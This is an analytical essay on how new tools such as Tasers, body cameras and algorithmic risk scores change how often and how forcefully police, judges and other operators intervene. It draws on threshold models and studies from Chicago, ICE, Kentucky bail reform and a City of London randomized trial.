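# How giving operators an AI capability changes how often and how hard they intervene

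## How a new tool can change the rate and severity of intervention

Police officers, security guards, content moderators and soldiers regularly decide whether to act against a person, a post or a target. Their employers keep giving them new equipment, including stun weapons such as the Taser, body-worn cameras and, increasingly, software that scores cases, flags them or recommends what to do. Tests of such software mostly measure its accuracy, but Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that accuracy gives little assurance about what people will do with the predictions. A separate question is whether having a tool changes how often and how hard its users act, even when it gives them no new information or wrong information. Here, an operator is the person who decides whether to act on a case, and an intervention is the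 act itself, such as a stop, a use of force, the removal of a post or a strike.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers decide whether to detain or release people during deportation proceedings. They consult a risk-assessment program that weighs the chance of flight and the danger to the public. The program could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor until June 5, 2017, when the agency removed the release option. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said the change brought the program into line with a presidential order on border enforcement, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions before and after the change. Releases, including releases on bond, fell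 from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent, while detentions rose from about 90 percent to about 95 percent.

The people in custody presumably did not become more dangerous overnight, so the change in the program looks like the cause, but it is harder to tell which part of the change was responsible. ICE altered the flight-risk scores at the same time, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from the effect of the missing recommendation. The agency also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. Superiors overruled officers' release decisions more often after the change, so some officers may have read the new software as an order. A tool can evidently change the rate of intervention, but it can do so in several ways, and telling them apart takes a little arithmetic.

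### Caseload, action rate and severity

Caseload is the number of cases that come before an operator in a given time. The action rate is the share of those cases in which the operator intervenes. Severity is how forceful an intervention is, on a scale that the researcher fixes before making any comparison. Then:

total interventions = caseload × action rate

total force = total interventions × mean severity

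Suppose operators in a monitoring room review 1,000 cases a month and act on 5 percent of them. New detection software triples the number of cases. Many of the new cases are weak, so the operators now act on 3 percent and use gentler measures.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Caseload | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Action rate | 5% | 3% |
| Interventions | 50 | 90 |
| Mean severity | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total force | 100 | 135 |

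An auditor who samples single decisions in this room will find that operators intervene in a smaller share of cases and use less force when they do. Yet the public experiences 80 percent more interventions and 35 percent more force overall. It is just as easy to misread a total. If a police department's total use of force has gone up, its officers may have become quicker to use force, or they may only be answering more calls.

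*The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) notes that most earlier studies measured injuries per use-of-force incident, and that most of those studies found that Tasers lowered this rate. Total injuries equal this rate multiplied by the number of incidents, so if officers with Tasers use force more often, total injuries can rise even as injuries per incident fall.

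The "total force" line deserves some caution because it treats two interventions of severity 1 as equal to one of severity 2, and reasonable people will disagree about whether two shoves equal one baton blow. Counting interventions is easier than adding up force, so where a study reports both, the count is usually more reliable.

### The action threshold

What sets the action rate? A simple model of the operator's choice goes a long way. Let p be the operator's estimate of the probability that a case is real: that the suspect is armed, the post breaks the rules, the target is a combatant. Acting on a real case brings a benefit B. Acting on a false one does harm H. Acting also costs c either way, in time, paperwork and personal risk. If doing nothing counts as zero, the expected value of acting is

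pB − (1 − p)H − c

and this is positive when

p > (H + c) / (B + H).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. With B = 10, H = 8 and c = 2, it equals 10/18, or 0.56, so the operator acts only when the case is more likely real than not. If the operator gets a milder and easier tool, with H = 3 and c = 1, the threshold drops to 4/13, or 0.31. The operator now acts on cases with a 40 or 50 percent chance of being real, which they would previously have let go, even though the evidence is the same.

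The change in the action rate depends on how many cases fall between the old threshold and the new one. If 50 cases in 1,000 score above 0.56 and another 70 score between 0.31 and 0.56, lowering the threshold from 0.56 to 0.31 raises the rate from 5 percent to 12 percent. If hardly any cases fall in between, the rate barely changes. Two agencies can therefore adopt the same tool and see very different results without either having misused it.

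The model also works in reverse, and there is field evidence for this. The New York City Police Department began to require more documentation for street stops, which amounts to a rise in c. Mummolo studied the change in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, using millions of records and interviews with officers. According to Hausman's summary, stops fell and the share of searches that turned up contraband rose. A higher threshold should produce both changes, because officers first drop the stops they had least reason to make. The evidence comes from one city, and Princeton University's *Police officers highly motivated by supervisor scrutiny* (2017) adds that reporting bias is a concern and that it is hard to determine how long the effect lasts.

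The share of interventions that prove justified can help show how a tool has changed operators' decisions. That share should fall if the tool only lowers the threshold for intervening by making it easier, and rise if the tool helps operators tell real cases from false ones. Readers can't distinguish these effects from the number of interventions alone.

### A penalty for ignoring the machine

A flag or recommendation adds a term to the calculation. Suppose software marks a case as dangerous, the operator lets it go, and the danger turns out to be real. There is now a record of a warning and of the person who disregarded it. Call the extra cost to the operator k. It falls only on inaction in real cases, so inaction has an expected cost of pk, and the threshold becomes

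(H + c) / (B + H + k).

With k = 5, the threshold falls from 0.56 to 0.43, and the milder tool's threshold falls from 0.31 to 0.22. The flag may also raise p if the operator believes it, but the penalty lowers the threshold even for an operator who thinks the flag is worthless.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, develop this idea formally with the example of a judge who can jail or release a defendant. Without a machine's advice, the judge jails when the probability of a new crime or a missed court date exceeds the cost of a needless jailing divided by the sum of the costs of the two possible errors. (This is the formula above, with H + c as the cost of a needless jailing and B − c as the cost of a wrongful release.) They then add an extra cost for any error the judge makes by going against the machine's advice. Their reasons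 are partly institutional, such as audits and public backlash, and partly psychological, since people feel losses more keenly than gains and a recommendation can set the point from which they measure a loss.

They find that operators follow the advice more as the penalty grows. They also find that a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than no recommendation, because an operator who fears the penalty stops using what only the operator knows, such as how a defendant answered questions in court.

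Whether the penalty encourages or discourages intervention depends on the software's advice. If the software advises leaving a case alone, an operator who intervenes anyway and is wrong faces an extra penalty, so the threshold for intervening rises. An added penalty of 5 for that error raises it from 0.56 to 15/23, or 0.65.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* suggests that k exists outside the model. It found that judges who face competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow the software's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before an election. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. An approaching election changes what a judge stands to lose by ignoring a risk score, but it should not change what the score reveals about a defendant.

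### Substitution and expansion

Operators who get a new tool usually already have others. Ba and Grogger describe an officer who wants to make an arrest and can talk, use hands or draw a gun. The officer weighs how much time each option is expected to take, along with the expected injury to the officer, injury to the suspect (which the officer may take only partly into account) and discipline. By these measures, talking is the best option when the suspect is compliant, and the officer moves to more forceful options as resistance grows. A Taser adds an option somewhere in the middle of this range.

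When an officer uses a Taser in place of other force, that is substitution. It lowers mean severity if the Taser replaces a gun, but may well raise it if the Taser replaces a wrestling hold. Expansion is the use of force where there would have been none, as when an officer fires a Taser at someone who would eventually have come along, because it is quicker than several minutes of persuasion. Policing researchers call this habit "lazy cop syndrome". Substitution and expansion can occur in the same department, and the balance can shift. In Chicago, total force was about 10 percent higher at first, and about 14 percent lower after the department retrained its officers.

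Only expansion adds to the number of interventions, but it is hard to distinguish from replacing one kind of force with another. Chicago officers did not have to report minor force against a cooperative or passively resisting suspect unless someone was injured or alleged an injury. If an officer who used to pull such a suspect along by the arm now uses a Taser instead, the records show a new use of force.

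### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Operators can follow a tool's advice more than its reliability warrants, which is called automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes it as over-reliance that can persist despite contradictory information. Parasuraman and Riley's earlier *Humans and Automation* calls over-reliance "misuse". A related problem is complacency, a failure to check on the machine. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency appears when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. A system that triples the number of cases therefore also creates the conditions in which people stop checking.

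Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. Both definitions include a standard of reliability because an operator who accepts 95 percent of a system's alerts may be biased or may be right, and the acceptance rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

Operators can trust a tool's recommendations selectively. Hausman found that before the 2017 change, ICE officers overrode the program's release recommendations well over half the time and its detention recommendations almost never. They trusted the program when it recommended what they were already inclined to do, or when a mistake would have milder consequences for them. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded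 mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

Automation bias can also reduce intervention, because an operator who over-trusts a "no threat" label will act too rarely. Operators who rely heavily on advice are not necessarily misjudging the machine. They may be responding sensibly to k because they want to keep their jobs.

### How to isolate an accuracy-independent shift

Operators may act more often after receiving a tool simply because they now know more. An accuracy-independent shift is a change in how often or how severely they act on cases with the same evidence, so better information cannot explain it. Researchers can detect such a shift in three ways.

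Tasers and body cameras offer unusually clean tests of whether a new tool changes intervention for reasons other than better detection, because neither device helps an officer judge whether a suspect is dangerous. If use of force changes when officers receive either one, and the officers and calls are otherwise comparable, better detection is not the reason.

Researchers can give operators random advice without telling them it is random, as experimenters have done with simulated strike decisions. An operator who reverses a judgment because of this advice is not responding to new information about the target. If advice to act and advice to hold back influence operators equally, the overall action rate stays the same, and researchers can detect the influence only by comparing the decisions that followed each kind of advice.

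Another method is to show operators the same case with and without a flag or score. The comparison is complicated because an informative score changes beliefs as well as behavior. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) addressed this problem by splitting 2,140 online participants into groups. Some estimated the risk that a defendant or loan applicant posed, and others decided whether to detain the defendant or refuse the loan. Within each group, some saw a computer's risk score and some did not. The estimates made it possible to compare decisions at equal perceived risk. In the loan setting, people who saw the score were more cautious at every level of perceived risk, a shift that cut government aid by 8.3 percent in simulations. In the bail setting, people who saw the score reacted more sharply to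 increases in risk. The participants were laypeople, and the perceived risk behind each decision was an average of other people's estimates, because asking the deciders would have prompted them to think about risk.

A change in Kentucky law comes closer to the same test in real courtrooms. Judges there could already hear a defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high) from a court officer by phone. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation not to require money for release in low and moderate cases. It did not change how the levels were calculated. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reasoned that if recommendations only inform, judges who already knew the risk level should not have changed their decisions, whereas if recommendations change the consequences of a mistake, lenient decisions should increase. They increased by 30 to 40 percent in marginal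 cases. That range accounts for judges who had not been using the risk levels before the law made them a mandatory part of the call.

In Albright's interpretation, judges followed the state's advice because they could then share any blame with the state. This seems plausible, though judges could also see from the statute what legislators wanted, and some may simply have complied. Either way, judges intervened less without having new information about defendants.

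Experiments that show a tool's output in only some cases can misestimate the effect of showing it in all of them, as Raji and Liu work out mathematically. In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, a single judge saw risk scores only in even-numbered cases. A judge who sees scores half the time may start to ignore them for the sake of consistency, and would rely on them more if every case had one. Suppose the judge's responsiveness to the scores rises by 40 percentage points between seeing them in no cases and seeing them in all, and always following their advice would change the detention rate by 20 points. An experiment that shows scores in half the cases then understates the effect of a full rollout by 4 points. If frequent high-risk alerts tire the judge, the experiment overstates the effect instead. These results come from models and simulations, and Raji and Liu did not directly observe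 judges tiring, but they are a reason to treat any estimate of a flag's effect as specific to how often the flag appeared.

### From Tasers to AI

Tasers and cameras are imperfect stand-ins for AI because they carry no information. An AI alert may change both p and the threshold, and a good one will lead operators to act more often on real cases and less often on false ones. An alert also singles out one person, whereas a Taser is present at every encounter, and detection software finds cases that no one would otherwise have looked at. Taser studies can show that the use of force changes when its drawbacks change and information stays fixed, but they cannot show how large the effect would be for a system that also changes the information.

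Five mechanisms could produce a shift:

- A cheaper way to act lowers c, and often H, so cases that operators used to leave alone become worth acting on.
- The presence of the tool may make people more aggressive, a hypothesis that psychologists call the weapons effect when the tool is a weapon.
- Recording the operator changes the price of a mistake, whether the mistake is to act or to hold back.
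- A machine's recommendation on a single case can move p and can add k.
- A larger supply of cases raises the total even while the action rate falls.

### When more intervention is the right result

A higher action rate can be correct if operators were acting too seldom before. Predictions alone cannot settle how often they should act. Albright makes this point about bail, where a risk score ranks defendants but someone still has to choose how many to jail. Before the Kentucky recommendations, judges released 32 percent of defendants without requiring money. The state recommended doing so for every score below 14, which covered about 90 percent of cases. With the same predictions, a cut-off of 4 would have matched existing practice, and a cut-off of 2 would have meant recommending that judges be harsher.

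The B, H and c in the threshold formula are those the operator experiences, which can differ from those the public experiences. For the officer with B = 10, H = 8 and c = 2, suppose c is pointless paperwork. Removing it would lower the threshold from 10/18, or 0.56, to 8/18, or 0.44, so the officer currently does not act on real cases with probabilities between 0.44 and 0.56. A tool that removes the paperwork will raise the action rate, and that increase is justified.

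Whether the milder tool's threshold of 0.31 is correct depends on whether the harm of a mistaken use really has fallen from 8 to 3. If the harm is still 8 and the officer only believes the tool is gentle, the threshold should be 9/18, or 0.50, and interventions between 0.31 and 0.50 do more harm than good on average. The action rate is the same in both cases, so judging a rise in interventions requires measuring how much the tool harms the people it is used on.

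## Tasers as a cheaper way to use force

A Taser is a handheld weapon that fires two darts, each on a thin wire up to 30 feet long. Current flowing between the darts makes the target's muscles contract, so the person usually falls and cannot resist until the current stops. Officers can also press the device against someone and use pain to make them comply.

During the unrest of the 1960s, a US presidential commission recommended giving police a non-lethal way to overcome resistance. Jack Cover, a NASA scientist, patented the Taser in 1974 and later redesigned it with Patrick Smith, who co-founded the company now called Axon. The number of American police agencies that gave their officers Tasers rose from about 500 in 2000 to more than 17,000 in 2013, according to Sierra-Arévalo's *Technological Innovation and Police Officers’ Understanding and Use of Force* (2019).

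Police departments hoped that Tasers would reduce shootings and spare officers and suspects injuries from fights. Most people hit by a Taser suffer minor injuries or none, but some are hurt when they fall, and Ba and Grogger note that more than 200 people have died after a shock.

### What each option costs the officer

In Ba and Grogger's model, the officer picks the option with the lowest expected cost. Some invented numbers illustrate what happens when a Taser is added to the options.

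| The suspect | Talk | Hands | Gun | Taser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| argues but would eventually give in | 4 | 5 | 30 | 3 |
| raises both fists | 12 | 8 | 25 | 5 |
| advances with a knife | 60 | 40 | 20 | 15 |

Without a Taser, the officer talks to the first suspect, wrestles the second and shoots the third, but an officer with a Taser uses it on all three. The Taser prevents one shooting and one fight, but the officer uses force three times instead of twice.

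Small changes in the Taser's cost can change what the officer does. Suppose new rules add 2 to it in every case, because officers now expect questions afterwards. The officer goes back to talking to the first suspect, because the Taser now costs 5 and talking costs 4, but still uses the Taser on the other two. This modest penalty prevents the unnecessary use and keeps the useful ones. A penalty of 6 would be too much, because it would raise the Taser's cost in the knife case to 21 and the officer would shoot.

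Reliability matters most in the knife case. Taser darts spread as they fly and work better when they land far apart. WCBE (2019), an Ohio public radio station, reported that the darts needed 7 or 9 feet to get 12 inches apart on Axon's earlier models, but need 4 feet on the newer Taser 7. If the officer thinks the Taser has a one-in-four chance of failing against the knife, and failure would add another 40 to the cost, the Taser's expected cost rises from 15 to 25 and the gun again has the lower expected cost. So a Taser that sometimes fails can easily replace talking and wrestling without replacing much gun use.

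Chicago's records suggest why officers might prefer a Taser. Officers were hurt in 16.5 percent of Taser incidents, compared with 26 percent of incidents involving what Ba and Grogger call intermediate force, such as pepper spray and police dogs, and 53.6 percent involving major force, such as punches and batons. Suspects were hurt in 36.9 percent of Taser incidents, 22.3 percent of intermediate-force incidents and 41 percent of major-force incidents. Replacing pepper spray with a Taser therefore looks safer for the officer and riskier for the suspect. Officers choosing a weapon have little other information, but these are raw rates, and the suspects in each group may have behaved quite differently.

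### Chicago, 2005 to 2015

Chicago's police department bought its first Tasers in 2004 and gave them only to sergeants and field training officers (Ba and Grogger call both groups "sergeants"). In March 2010 it issued about 400 more to patrol officers, aiming for one in every patrol car. Officers probably faced little risk of discipline for using one, because from 2009 the city's understaffed oversight agency investigated Taser incidents only if they involved serious injury, death, a minor or someone aged 65 or over.

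Ba and Grogger obtained 36,112 reports from 2005 to 2015 that officers filed after using force, and sorted each incident by the most serious force used. The records leave out juvenile suspects. To account for changes that affected the whole department, such as a rise in crime, they compared the change among patrol officers with the change among sergeants, who had Tasers throughout. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new Tasers.

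The table gives monthly incidents per 100 officers. The rows for other force are the total minus the Taser incidents.

| | Jan 2005 – Feb 2010 | Mar 2010 – Aug 2012 | Sep 2012 – Dec 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol: Taser | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Patrol: other force | 2.57 | 2.57 | 2.37 |
| **Patrol: all force** | **2.59** | **3.12** | **2.63** |
| Sergeants: Taser | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Sergeants: other force | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.68 |
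| **Sergeants: all force** | **1.62** | **1.87** | **2.03** |

After March 2010, use of force rose by 0.53 incidents among patrol officers and by 0.25 among sergeants. Ba and Grogger's formal estimate of the difference is 0.277, or a little over 10 percent of the earlier patrol rate. This suggests an increase, but the standard error is 0.168, so the 95 percent range runs from a fall of about 2 percent to a rise of about 23 percent.

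The estimates for each type of force suggest that a little under half of the additional Taser incidents replaced other reported force and the rest were new. This assumes that patrol officers' other force would otherwise have risen by 0.23, as the sergeants' did. It stayed at 2.57. If it would have stayed there anyway, nearly all the new Taser incidents were additional force.

The size of the increase also depends on whether absolute or percentage changes are compared. Patrol officers' total rose by 20 percent and sergeants' by 15 percent, so comparing percentages leaves a rise of only about 4 percent. Ba and Grogger preferred to compare absolute changes because the two groups had moved in parallel on that measure before 2010. In their proportional models, the groups failed the test of parallel movement for 7 of 13 outcomes. This is a reasonable ground for their choice, but the size of the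 increase remains uncertain.

Sergeants are also an awkward comparison group because patrol officers who wanted a Taser at the scene before 2010 may have called a sergeant, which they no longer needed to do once they had their own. Ba and Grogger therefore counted only incidents that sergeants handled without patrol officers. When they included the shared incidents, all their estimates of the Taser's effect were lower.

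### Did retraining reverse the increase?

In late 2012 the department bought a new model of Taser and required officers to recertify. By then Axon had added material on heart and breathing risks, people at higher risk of harm, and officers' personal liability for excessive force to its training course. Ba and Grogger estimate that, from September 2012, the availability of Tasers reduced patrol officers' total use of force by about 14 percent (0.368 incidents per 100 officers a month in their text, 0.378 in their table). They conclude that training appears to matter.

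Patrol officers used force slightly more often after 2012 than before they had Tasers (2.63 incidents against 2.59), so the table doesn't show that retraining brought force below its original level. The estimated fall comes from a comparison with sergeants, whose use of force rose from 1.62 to 2.03 over the same years. The method assumes that patrol officers' use of force would have risen similarly.

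Replacing one kind of force with another cannot explain a lower total either. Ba and Grogger estimate 0.51 more Taser incidents and 0.88 fewer incidents of other kinds after 2012, so each Taser incident would have had to replace 1.7 others. Tasers could reduce the total if suspects gave in at the sight of one and the officer filed no report. Sierra-Arévalo, who observed three urban departments between 2014 and 2018, saw officers threaten suspects with Tasers in ways that left no physical evidence. But a simpler explanation is that sergeants' use of force was rising for unrelated reasons.

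Taser use, however, fell abruptly in late 2012, by 0.29 incidents per 100 officers a month among both patrol officers and sergeants. The cause was evidently something that affected both groups, and either the recertification or the new model could explain it. Courts had also become stricter. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers Chicago took a stricter view of Taser use in a case about a person who would not release his arms for handcuffing, part of a wider shift that the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, describes. The ruling came too early to explain the sudden drop by itself, but it may have shaped what officers learned in 2012.

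Everyone was retrained, so there is no untrained group for comparison, and Ba and Grogger say their method cannot evaluate the retraining. Research on other police training gives no strong reason to assume that it did or didn't work. City Journal's *Police De-Escalation Training* (2026) describes earlier studies as mixed on whether teaching officers to defuse confrontations reduces force.

The two groups did differ in their use of other force. Among sergeants, it rose by 0.45 as they used their Tasers less, which is what one would expect if they had been using Tasers in its place. Among patrol officers, it fell by 0.20, though it should have risen if their Taser incidents had mostly replaced fights and pepper spray. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and a general decline in confrontations on patrol could produce the same figures. Still, it is some evidence that many of the Taser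 incidents of 2010 to 2012 were avoidable.

### Injuries

When Tasers arrived, the share of patrol incidents in which an officer was hurt fell by 22 percent, from 32 to 25 percent. But because there were more incidents, the number with an injured officer fell by only 7 percent, from 0.83 to 0.77 per 100 officers a month. After 2012 it fell further, to 0.67. Ba and Grogger estimate a reduction of 0.225 for that later period, with a standard error of 0.050. This is the best-supported benefit in the study, and most of it comes from a change among patrol officers rather than among sergeants.

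Suspects did not see the same benefit. About a quarter of patrol incidents injured a suspect in all three periods. As incidents became more frequent, the number that injured a suspect rose from 0.68 to 0.78 per 100 officers a month, then fell to 0.65. Neither change is distinguishable from zero after accounting for sergeants. The racial and ethnic makeup of the people officers used force on did not change detectably either.

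These counts don't distinguish a bruise from a fractured skull, because the department withheld the severity of injuries. They also seem to leave out the small wounds the darts make. One earlier study found that Tasers injured 81 percent of suspects if those wounds counted and 32 percent if they did not, and Chicago's 36.9 percent is much closer to the second figure. Whether Tasers appear to raise or lower suspects' injuries can depend on whether dart wounds count as injuries.

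*Comparing Safety Outcomes in Police Use-Of-Force Cases for Law Enforcement Agencies* (Taylor, Woods and colleagues, 2012) compared seven agencies that adopted Tasers with six similar agencies that did not, using data from the two years before adoption and the two years after. The results were more favorable. The agencies with Tasers did better on six of nine safety measures, including injuries to officers, injuries to suspects and severe injuries to suspects, though there was no difference in suspects' deaths. The outside comparison group is an advantage over Chicago, where everyone in the comparison already carried a Taser. But the study looked only at cases where officers had used force, so it can't show whether Tasers led them to use force on more people.

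The effect of Tasers may also depend on which officers receive them. In a University of Virginia thesis, Podratsky estimated that giving Tasers to a selected group of officers reduced officers' injuries from unarmed assaults by 38 percent, but that extending them to every patrol officer left injuries 7 percent above the starting level. That conflicts with Chicago, where officers' injuries fell after patrol officers received Tasers. Perhaps the officers chosen first had better training or judgment. The officers Sierra-Arévalo interviewed similarly described young, inexperienced colleagues as the ones who used Tasers excessively.

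### Do Tasers replace guns?

The strongest evidence that Tasers can replace other weapons comes from a training experiment. Sousa, Ready and Ault randomly assigned officers in Las Vegas to go through staged encounters with or without a Taser, with 32 officers in each group. In the most dangerous encounter, where a suspect lifted a cinder block overhead and advanced, Ba and Grogger report that 17 of the 32 officers without Tasers used their guns, compared with 7 of the 32 who had Tasers. Officers with Tasers also used less pepper spray and fewer baton blows against a suspect who wanted a fistfight.

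Another scene tested whether officers would use Tasers unnecessarily. A driver with an outstanding warrant argued, refused to put his hands on the car and tried to get back in, but never attacked. Officers with Tasers behaved no differently from those without. This is some evidence against "lazy cop syndrome", but the officers knew they were in an exercise, and none was at the end of a long shift with more calls waiting. The cinder block scene also favored the Taser, because it gave officers time to consider something other than a gun.

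Ba and Grogger found no significant change in firearm use in Chicago, and they reached the same conclusion in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019), which studied the months around the policy change. For 2010 to 2012, the estimate is slightly positive, and its 95 percent range excludes a fall of more than about a sixth. For the years after 2012, the range includes a fall of more than four-fifths. Even with 733 firearm incidents, many more than earlier studies had, there are too few later data to distinguish a policy that had no effect from one that greatly reduced firearm use.

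One might also expect little change in Chicago because sergeants already had Tasers in 2009. A patrol officer could call for one in a slow standoff, where a Taser has the best chance of replacing a gun, so putting Tasers in patrol cars mainly helped in fast encounters. Sierra-Arévalo's interviews are consistent with this. Officers described using Tasers when they believed a shooting would have been justified, particularly when the suspect was mentally ill. Those accounts are plausible but depend on the officers' own view of what they would otherwise have done.

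A newer study, *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (Monroe, Hatz and Eck, 2024), examines what happens when Tasers become harder to use. US appeals courts differ on when a Taser counts as excessive force, and they have changed their positions over time. In 2016, for example, the Fourth Circuit ruled that officers could not use one on a person who was resisting but was stationary and not violent (*Evaluating the 4th Circuit’s decision to limit officer use of Tasers*, 2022). The study compared places where the courts changed their position with places where they did not. When courts became more restrictive, police shot and killed more people.

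If the courts caused those deaths, Tasers must have been replacing guns more often than the Chicago data suggest. But rulings like the Fourth Circuit's forbid Tasers in encounters where nobody should be shooting. For such a ruling to increase deaths, officers would have to become wary of Tasers even where they remain legal, just as the penalty of 6 in the example makes the officer choose the gun again in the knife case. That could happen if departments responded with broad restrictions or if officers misunderstood the law. Shootings may also have been rising already in the affected states. The country has only a dozen regional appeals courts, so a few rulings may account for much of the result.

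Together, these studies make it likely that officers sometimes use a Taser where they would otherwise have fired a gun. None shows that giving Tasers to more officers reduces shootings across a whole department, which is what departments have claimed when buying them.

### Counts from other American departments

Few other studies measure whether total force rises when police adopt Tasers. The Washington State Patrol recorded 269 use-of-force incidents in 2005, the year before it adopted Tasers, and 469 in 2007, the year after, an increase of 74 percent. Monthly incidents also rose sharply in Orlando, Florida, but fell in Austin, Texas, although it is unclear whether the Austin figures count incidents or the officers involved in them.

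The researchers who published these counts were right not to attribute the changes to Tasers, because there was no comparison group and crime or reporting rules may have changed in the same years. A comparison group made a large difference in Chicago, where patrol officers' use of force rose by 20 percent when Tasers arrived, but about half of that increase disappeared once Ba and Grogger subtracted the increase among sergeants. Other changes would have to be large to account for a 74 percent increase, but that figure is still not an estimate of the Tasers' effect.

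### Drawing and firing in England and Wales

A Taser can end a confrontation without being fired. British officers have to report using one even when they only draw it, aim it, put its red targeting dot on someone or let it spark as a warning. Researchers can therefore count how often officers bring out a Taser separately from how often they shock someone with it.

In the year to March 2025, officers in England and Wales reported using Tasers 33,421 times, according to the Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025). They discharged the weapon in 2,557 of those cases and did not in 30,262. The remaining 602 reports don't include the type of use. Officers therefore shocked or tried to shock someone in about 8 percent of the cases where the type of use is known, and they fired more than once in 22 percent of those discharges. Each report covers one officer and one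 person, so two officers aiming at the same man produce two reports.

Whether Tasers have made British policing more forceful depends on how one ranks a drawn Taser, and that ranking affects more than nine-tenths of the reports. If drawing a Taser is less forceful than a wrestling hold, most Taser use is mild and may well prevent something worse. A person with a Taser's red dot on their chest might rank it as more forceful.

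Taser reports roughly doubled between the year to March 2018 and the year to March 2021, from about 17,000 to about 34,500, and have been stable since. The Home Office attributes the rise to more trained officers, more available Tasers and better record-keeping, but its figures can't show how much each contributed. They also can't show whether Tasers replaced guns, because police shootings are rare and their number varies a lot by chance. Police in England and Wales shot at people in between 2 and 13 incidents a year from 2016 to 2025, according to the Home Office's *Police use of firearms statistics, April 2024 to March 2025*.

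In 65 percent of the reports involving Tasers or baton rounds, officers listed the person's possession of a weapon as a factor. Unless officers heavily exaggerate this, most British Taser use is not a way to avoid a few minutes of conversation. The other 35 percent could include such uses, along with many against people who were unarmed but violent.

Total recorded force can also rise while Taser use stays flat or falls. In England and Wales, reports of force rose by 9 percent in the year to March 2025 while Taser reports barely changed. The Home Office thinks better recording of common tactics such as handcuffing probably explains much of the rise. In Northern Ireland, recorded force rose by 20 percent in the year to March 2026, to 22,827 uses, while Taser use fell, according to the police service's own statistics (PSNI, *Use of Force by the Police in Northern Ireland*, 2026). National totals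 like these are poor evidence of how carrying a Taser affects an officer's behavior, and a randomized trial is more informative. *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, by Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, reports that a randomized trial in the City of London found more force when officers carried Tasers.

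## Carrying a Taser without firing it

The City of London Police, which covers the business district at the center of London, let Ariel and colleagues turn its rollout of Tasers to frontline officers into an experiment. Between June 2016 and June 2017, the researchers randomly chose 400 shifts on which some officers would carry Tasers and compared them with 400 on which none would, according to the University of Cambridge, where Ariel worked. Officers dealt with 5,981 incidents in all.

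Officers who carried a Taser used force 48 percent more often than officers on the shifts without Tasers. Their colleagues on the same shifts who didn't carry one used force 19 percent more often, and the rate across the whole police force was 23 percent higher. Yet during the trial officers drew a Taser only nine times and shocked someone twice.

So most of the extra force didn't come from Tasers. The trial counted everything from handcuffing to CS spray, an irritant. If nine Taser uses accounted for a 23 percent rise, officers on the other shifts would have used force only about 39 times in some 3,000 incidents, which seems far too few. The colleagues also had no Tasers. Substitution can't explain this result, because it should have reduced other kinds of force. In Chicago, by contrast, the added force among patrol officers consisted of Taser incidents.

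Published accounts of the trial agree on the direction of the result but not on every detail. In the lecture *What Police Wear and Why It Matters*, Ariel (2019) described 678 shifts over six months. According to the slides, about 40 percent of the officers on a Taser shift carried one. With that share, increases of 48 and 19 percent would average about 31 percent, not 23, so the three figures probably have different denominators.

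### Who or what caused the extra force?

Ariel's explanation is that suspects see the Taser, take it as a threat and become more aggressive, and officers respond with more force. At least four other explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Force by colleagues without Tasers | If officers hid the Taser |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects react to the sight of it | Rises when a carrier is present | The increase disappears |
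| Officers grow bolder | Rises if they count on the carrier for backup | The increase remains |
| Carriers take the harder incidents | Falls | The increase among carriers remains |
| Carriers were more forceful officers to begin with | Stays the same | The increase remains |
| Officers record force more fully | Rises only if they also report more | The increase remains |

Carrying a Taser can make an officer bolder even if it stays in its holster. In the earlier example of a suspect who argues but would eventually give in, talking had a downside of 4 for the officer and using hands had a downside of 5. Part of that 5 is the risk that the suspect fights back. An officer with a Taser has less to fear from a fight, so the downside of using hands might drop to 3, and the officer would then grab the suspect instead of talking. A colleague standing alongside gets some of the same protection.

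In *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*, the Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, objected that carriers are sent to more dangerous incidents because they have a Taser. It added that the City force is small and unusual, with fewer than 700 officers. Being sent to more dangerous incidents could explain part of the gap between carriers and their colleagues, but it can't easily explain the overall rise in force. The trial assigned Tasers to shifts at random, so drunken crowds and violent callouts should have fallen about equally on both kinds of shift. If carriers had only taken dangerous incidents from their colleagues, the colleagues would have used less force and the total would have stayed about the same. The total could still have risen if dispatchers gave carriers calls that would otherwise have gone to specialist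 units outside the trial.

The force trained 84 frontline officers, 58 of whom qualified. Although shifts were randomized, these 58 were assigned to the Taser shifts and only occasionally worked the others, according to Ariel's slides. Ariel has said that the Taser was the only difference between the two conditions, but by that description the officers differed too.

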